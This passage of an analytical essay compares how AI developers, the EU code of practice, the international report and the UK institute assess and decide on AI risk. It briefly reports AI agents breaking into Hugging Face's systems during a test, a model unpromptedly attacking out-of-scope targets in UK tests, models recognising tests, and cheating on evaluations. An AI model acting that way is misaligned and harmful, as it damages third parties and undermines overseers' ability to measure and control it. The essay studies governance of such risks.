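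The day after it released Mythos 5.2, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold after all, in an update to its filing with the US securities regulator before a sale of shares. Its policy applies when the company observes "or expects" the specified acceleration, and Anthropic based its decision on what it expected from future models. This wording favored caution because the company did not have to wait until it had measured a doubling.

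Small choices about counting can affect this kind of evidence too. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were not close to automating AI research. METR criticised Anthropic's staff survey and found that the company had counted a missing response to one question as a negative one. In an updated review that allowed for Anthropic's expected corrections, METR no longer objected to how the evidence was presented, but still recommended a larger survey with more detailed answer options.

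### Writing down when to depart from a default

OpenAI's biology ratings resemble the EPA's defaults, because the company applied the same presumption to two successive models for the same reason. But a default also needs a rule for when to depart from it. In its August 2026 statement on Astra, OpenAI did not say what result would have let it rule out Critical. Without such a rule, outsiders cannot tell whether a lower rating for a later model reflects better evidence or less caution.

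A developer could state a condition for dropping a default that is impractical to meet. Suppose it promised to treat every capable model as High unless a trial ruled out a 1.4-fold improvement in novices' success. If the model in fact made no difference and 6.6 percent of novices succeeded without it, the trial would need about 2,000 people per group to have an 80 percent chance of ruling out that improvement. It would also have to finish before the model was obsolete. Two new models came out during the eight-week trial by Hong and colleagues, who published their results six months after it ended. The default would therefore be permanent in practice, as McClellan and North complained of conservative assumptions for carcinogens. A condition based on expert agreement would be easier to meet, but a developer could also bend it more easily by choosing the experts.

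Developers also change the thresholds themselves. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new chemical and biological weapons. The same month, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its framework because models were approaching or reaching its critical thresholds. (Hugging Face is a company whose systems OpenAI's agents broke into during a July test.) OpenAI had apparently not published a new version by early December.

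A company has good reasons to revise rules it wrote before it had such models. But a developer that redefines a threshold as its own model approaches it knows which product the change will affect. The Red Book committee wanted agencies to avoid that situation. The developer could reduce suspicion by rating the model under both the old and new definitions. Similarly, the 2009 National Academy of Sciences committee wanted the EPA to show how replacing a default changed an estimate.

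Anthropic's 2026 policy puts less emphasis on ruling thresholds in or out and more on an overall assessment of risk, according to hugobowne's summary in *Section 2*. An overall assessment, like the fuller account that McClellan and North wanted, avoids forcing an uncertain result into a yes or no, but it also makes it harder to hold the company to a commitment. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi relays Nathan Calvin's complaint that the policy abandoned earlier promises to slow down or stop if the company could not provide enough assurance about the risk.

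OpenAI has moved towards requiring evidence of safety at more points. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, describes safety reviews that a model must pass before it moves from research to internal use and then to release. The company also uses safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The people who want to proceed therefore have to justify doing so, although the strictness of the process depends on what the reviewers accept.

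According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's leaders have also proposed that all companies demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to exceed a common threshold of ability. They favour using perplexity, alongside other tests, to gauge ability. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and a better model has a lower perplexity.

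If the threshold were a limit on perplexity, testers would not have to score cheating or count novices. But Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledges that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders cannot verify the values OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code. Perplexity also has no fixed relation to harm, so whoever set the limit would still have to judge how much danger a given value represents and how much danger to allow.

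## Who assesses AI risk and who decides what is acceptable

Anthropic and OpenAI test their own models, judge the results and decide whether to release the models. The EPA also both assesses and regulates chemicals, but it doesn't earn money by selling them. The cut-off formula from the dioxin debate shows how a developer's own interests can change its decision. Suppose that missing a danger is 99 times as bad for society as a false alarm, so that a developer should act whenever the probability of danger exceeds 1 percent. If the developer bears all the harm from a false alarm but only a tenth of the harm from a missed danger, its ratio falls to 9.9 and its cut-off rises to about 9 percent. An honest company could therefore read the evidence correctly and still take risks that other people would reject.

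Other bodies now share some of the work. The 1983 committee opposed moving assessment to a separate organisation, and the EU later did so for food, but in both systems public authorities made the final decision. With AI, the developer usually still makes it:

| Arrangement | Who estimates the risk | Who decides whether it is acceptable | Who can check the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer acting alone | The developer | The developer | The public, as far as the developer publishes it |
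| International AI Safety Report | Independent experts | Nobody within the process | Outside reviewers before publication, and any reader afterwards |
| EU code of practice | The developer, with some outside evaluators | The developer | The EU's AI Office in detail, the public in summary |
| UK AI Security Institute | Government scientists | The developer | The public, as far as the institute publishes it |

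### An international report without recommendations

Governments asked for the International AI Safety Report at a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, published in February 2026, under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) summarises what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how people can manage them, but makes no specific policy recommendations. An advisory panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations gave technical feedback only, and the writers had full discretion over the content. The published list of nominating countries includes China but not the United States, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based.

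Leaving out recommendations probably makes it easier for rival governments to take part, since none of them has to endorse another's regulations. The rule doesn't cover the forewords, and in one of them an Indian minister calls responsible openness of AI models and fair access to computing power essential.

The writers still had to choose which risks to cover. The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, but the 2026 edition leaves these out to concentrate on "emerging risks", which arise from the most advanced AI abilities. Bengio and colleagues explain that careful analysis is most useful where uncertainty is greatest, and that a United Nations panel will consider broader concerns. Their choice is a judgment about priorities, and someone harmed by a biased hiring system might disagree with it. But the writers state the change and their reasons for it, so critics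 can see what to dispute.

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) object to similar priorities in academic research. They reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk and found that many made bold claims with little support, including some about machines becoming conscious. Few considered infrastructure, politics or the power of large technology companies. Bareis and colleagues want researchers and regulators to pay less attention to the worst imaginable outcome and more to how society already uses AI.

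Their evidence is a weak basis for judging the quality of the international report, because they searched for papers in September 2024 and excluded work without peer review, which they acknowledge dominates the debate. Bengio and colleagues also give loss of control only about eight of the report's roughly 50 pages on risks, and give about half to misuse such as fraud and cyberattacks. Still, ministers have limited time and may spend less of it on a risk that a well-known report leaves out.

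Value judgments also enter through the wording of claims about risk. Bengio and colleagues write that current techniques can reduce AI failures, but not to "the level required in many high-stakes settings", which is a mixed claim in Leonard Dung's terms. Measurements can establish a failure rate, but a hospital or an airline has to decide how low that rate must be.

The executive summary makes a less obvious choice when it states that current systems lack the capabilities to escape human control with no clear way for people to regain it. It then warns that models increasingly recognise tests, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. The obvious weaknesses of current systems support the first statement, but the warning makes it less certain. A more cautious writer could have said that testers had not found such capabilities. OpenAI took the more cautious approach with its biology ratings.

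The writers do stay neutral on when to regulate. They describe an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act early may adopt useless or harmful rules, and governments that wait may leave people unprotected. They leave readers to decide whether a false alarm or a missed danger is worse. They also present four scenarios for AI progress up to 2030, from stagnation to acceleration, rather than a single forecast. McClellan and North wanted EPA assessors to treat competing models of cancer risk in much the same way.

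### The EU code: separate steps, same company

Bengio also helped to write rules that require a decision. He was one of three chairs who drafted the safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025). Another was Marietje Schaake, a senior adviser to the international report. Both helped to describe the evidence in the report and to tell companies, through the code, what to do about it. The Red Book's conceptual distinction allows the same people to do both.

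The European Commission published the code in July 2025 as a voluntary way for companies to comply with the EU's AI Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called its safety and security chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their most advanced models. The chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, covers models that pose "systemic risk". It names four such risks that every developer must consider: loss of control, large cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents.

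A developer that signs the code agrees to follow four steps before it releases a model:

1. Identify the systemic risks.
2. Analyse each one, including the probability and severity of harm.
3. Determine whether the risks are acceptable.
4. If they are not, add safeguards or restrict the model, and repeat the process.

The second step is close to what the Red Book called risk assessment, and the third belongs to risk management. The code's term "systemic risk assessment" covers the first three steps. The developer carries out all of them. To judge acceptability, it has to define measurable tiers of risk in advance, based on what models can do, including at least one tier that its model has not reached. It chooses the tiers itself and has to justify them.

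AIGI (2025), an AI governance group at Oxford University, argued that defining an unacceptable level of risk forces people to decide how much risk they will accept. That is an advantage over a vague promise to be careful. But under the code, the developer's managers make this decision and accept the risk on behalf of everyone else.

The code does encourage some separation within a company. A company can comply by putting an executive, such as a chief risk officer, in charge of monitoring and assessing risks, provided that this person doesn't also run research or product development. The executives responsible for research or products still manage the risks, and a board committee oversees them. This resembles the functional separation that Codex recommends for food safety, although everyone involved works for, or answers to, the same company.

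When the developer applies its tiers, it also has to add a safety margin, which should allow for tests that failed to bring out a model's full ability, improvements after testing, and users who get around safeguards. The EPA put much of its caution about carcinogens into the risk estimate, but the code puts the margin in the later step, where a manager can see it. This reduces the danger of counting the same caution twice, as could have happened with the rat-liver slides. But the code requires only an "appropriate" margin, with no default like the toxicologists' factor of 100, so two developers could make the same estimate, apply different margins and reach opposite decisions.

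### What developers have to write down

The code's requirement for written reasons comes close to what the Red Book committee wanted. The developer has to send the EU's AI Office a report explaining why the risks are acceptable, what margin it used and how it made the decision. The report must describe the developer's assumptions, any outside evaluations and how the developer scored its own tests. It must also include at least five random samples of a model's answers or actions from each relevant test. The office could then see, for example, whether the developer had counted cheating as failure when it calculated a time horizon.

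The developer must also list foreseeable conditions under which its reasons would no longer hold, which addresses Zvi Mowshowitz's complaint about Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.2. A developer that changes its thresholds must record how and why.

Most of this information goes only to the AI Office. The developer must publish summaries when these are needed to assess or reduce systemic risk, but it may remove sensitive commercial information. Some secrecy is reasonable, since detailed results about biological weapons could help an attacker, but it also prevents outsiders from challenging a scoring rule they haven't seen.

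The office therefore needs enough experts to challenge it for them. When the code came out, its chairs and vice-chairs supported a proposal to enlarge the office's AI safety unit to 100 people. They also worried that nobody there had the job of following developments at the frontier of AI. A small staff might have time to check that a developer had supplied all the required documents, but not to examine the arguments in them.

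Even a careful review of each company's report would leave a gap, because risks that seem acceptable separately may be unacceptable together. The drafters assumed that the rules would apply to between 5 and 15 companies. Suppose that each of 15 companies accepts a chance of 1 in 1,000 per year that its models cause a catastrophe, and that these risks are independent. The chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is

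1 − 0.999¹⁵ ≈ 1.5 percent

Over ten years the total risk is about 14 percent. Under the code, each developer should consider the overall systemic risk from its own model, but nobody in this example has decided that 14 percent is acceptable. No company can make that decision alone, but a government could, by limiting the total risk and dividing it among the companies.

### Government testers

Government scientists at Britain's AI Security Institute can test a model and report what they find, but they cannot forbid its release. The institute grew out of a task force that the government set up in 2023, and it helps run the international report's secretariat. The EU code's drafters praised the institute for recruiting experts from leading AI companies, and noted that it has no regulation to enforce.

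For example, the institute tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's Astra with the company's cyber classifiers switched off, as The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). Without being asked, the model attacked targets outside its task through the software supply chain in 29.2 percent of simulated runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

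Switching off the classifiers is a conservative choice, and readers can allow for it because the test conditions are public. But the comparison does not establish what rate would be too high, or whether OpenAI's safeguards reduce the rate enough. OpenAI made those judgments when it began releasing Astra on 3 September. The institute's findings became public on 28 September, so the public could not use them to argue against the release beforehand, even if OpenAI had seen them earlier.

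Leaving the decision to others lets the institute work with a developer without becoming its opponent. It may also help the institute stay independent of politicians who want AI companies to invest in Britain. The drawback is that everyone can assume somebody else is responsible for safety. A developer may mention government testing to reassure its customers, even though the testers never said the model was safe enough.

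### Outside evaluators and auditors

In the expert survey *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), between 62 and 87 percent of respondents, depending on the type of risk, agreed that independent audits before release would reduce systemic risk, and 98 percent thought such audits were technically feasible. These are opinions about a measure that developers had hardly tried at the time, and they don't settle who should act on an auditor's findings.

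In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to embed evaluators from outside organisations. Anthropic committed to doing so, and according to the news agency ANI, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged that his company would do the same. An embedded evaluator could see choices that published reports leave out. METR's discovery of the miscounted response in Anthropic's staff survey shows the value of such access.

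Later that month, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord. The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), described provisions for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. Illinois has an audit law, which still binds a company if its managers change their minds.

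The value of these measures depends on what the outsiders are allowed to do. The EU code counts an evaluator as independent only if it does not depend on the developer for money, operations or management and is free to reach its own conclusions. After a release, developers must give a suitable number of such evaluators free access to their models, including the versions with the fewest safeguards, unless a model is no riskier than one already assessed. A developer may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it can normally delay publication of their findings by no more than 30 business days. An embedded evaluator who needs the company's permission to publish would have better access than these independent evaluators but less freedom.

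Auditors also need a standard to judge a company against. If they use the company's own framework, they can find that it skipped a test or ignored a threshold, but they cannot judge whether a threshold is too lenient. For that, they would need a standard from a legislature or regulator, or permission to apply their own values. Letting auditors apply their own values would move the decision about what risk is acceptable from one private organisation to another.

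### Whether technical experts should stay out of the decision

Technical bodies have good reasons not to judge whether a risk is acceptable. Their expertise gives them no special authority over how much risk society should take, as many members of the 1994 committee argued about carcinogens. And if a technical body recommended a ban, supporters of AI might start to distrust its measurements.

But when assessors decline to judge, the default outcome stands. When the 1994 committee made no recommendation, the EPA's cautious defaults stayed in place and protected the public. If a testing body declines to say whether a new AI model is safe enough, and no law requires the developer to obtain permission, the developer decides whether to release it.

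The philosopher Shannon Vallor and the design researcher Ewa Luger criticised Britain's approach at the start, in the Edinburgh Futures Institute's *A shrinking path to safety*. In 2023, the government's task force was recruiting technical experts and calling technical evaluations critical. Vallor and Luger agreed that the government needed such people, but argued that a narrowly technical remit would hide other questions. The planned summit was meant to prevent "significant harm" and keep AI aligned with "our values and intentions", but technical training does not qualify someone to say which harms are significant or whose values count.

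Vallor and Luger gave two examples of what narrow expertise can miss. Engineers designed seatbelts and crash-test dummies for the average male body, and cars then killed women at higher rates. Pulse oximeters, which measure oxygen in the blood, often failed to detect dangerously low levels in patients with darker skin. They concluded that engineers need to work with social scientists, lawyers, philosophers and others.

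Vallor and Luger's examples make a stronger case for consulting a wider range of experts than for letting those experts decide. Whether a seatbelt protects women is a question of fact, and engineers could have answered it by running tests with suitable dummies. Other specialists might have noticed sooner that these tests were missing. But a philosopher on a government panel has no more right than an engineer to decide how many deaths are acceptable. Vallor and Luger are right that somebody should answer such questions openly, and a technical body can help by stating which ones it has left unanswered.

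### Post-normal science and the people at risk

The philosophers of science Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz wanted the public to take part in the assessment itself. In the early 1990s, they proposed "post-normal science" for situations where "facts are uncertain, values in dispute, stakes high, and decisions urgent". The name refers to Thomas Kuhn's "normal science", in which researchers solve puzzles within a framework they all accept. It also refers to a departure from policymaking that treats expert knowledge as a sufficient basis for decisions.

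In such situations, Funtowicz and Ravetz wanted an "extended peer community", including everyone with a stake in the issue, to examine the quality of the evidence. Weinberg had also defended the public's right to join debates on trans-scientific questions, but he wanted scientists to settle the scientific part first. Funtowicz and Ravetz doubted that anyone could separate the scientific part so neatly, and they cared more about handling uncertainty well than about reaching certainty.

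In 2025, the legal scholar Claudia Amodio applied post-normal science to AI in *A Post-Normal Science Framework for Rethinking EU AI Governance*. She argued that the AI Act recognises that AI is unpredictable but relies on risk categories and technical standards that assume people can know and control the risks. Companies strongly influence those standards, and she warned that the companies' priorities could come to look like objective technical requirements. Her warning is close to Jasanoff's argument about carcinogens.

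Amodio preferred two tools from UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture. One helps countries judge how ready they are for AI, and a first group of 50 countries has been trying it. Its steering committees include representatives of government, business, universities and civil society. The other is for assessing the ethical effects of a particular AI system in consultation with the people it may affect. For a hiring system, this could mean checking whether it rejects too many candidates from certain racial groups.

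These tools suit harms that people can recognise from experience. Someone rejected by a hiring system may know things about it that its designers do not. In the chatbot filter example, nurses could have explained why they ask about lethal doses of medicines before anyone labelled the questions harmful. Participation is harder to arrange for biological weapons because almost everyone is at risk, few people know the relevant biology, and some test results have to stay secret. People at a public meeting could not estimate how much a model helps a novice in a laboratory, but they could discuss how much help would be too much before anyone has tested a particular model.

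Participation also has the weakness Amodio saw in standard-setting, since companies can afford to attend every meeting and most members of the public cannot. An open process may then give a company's preferences more legitimacy than they would otherwise have. Organisers can reduce this problem by choosing participants at random or paying for their time, and by publishing which comments changed the result.

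The EU code gives the public a small part in the assessment. Its list of ways to gather information includes interviews with lay people, surveys and community consultations, but a developer can choose other methods. On acceptability, the code requires a developer to state whether and how outsiders, including governments, influence its decision to proceed, but a developer can comply by stating that outsiders have no influence.
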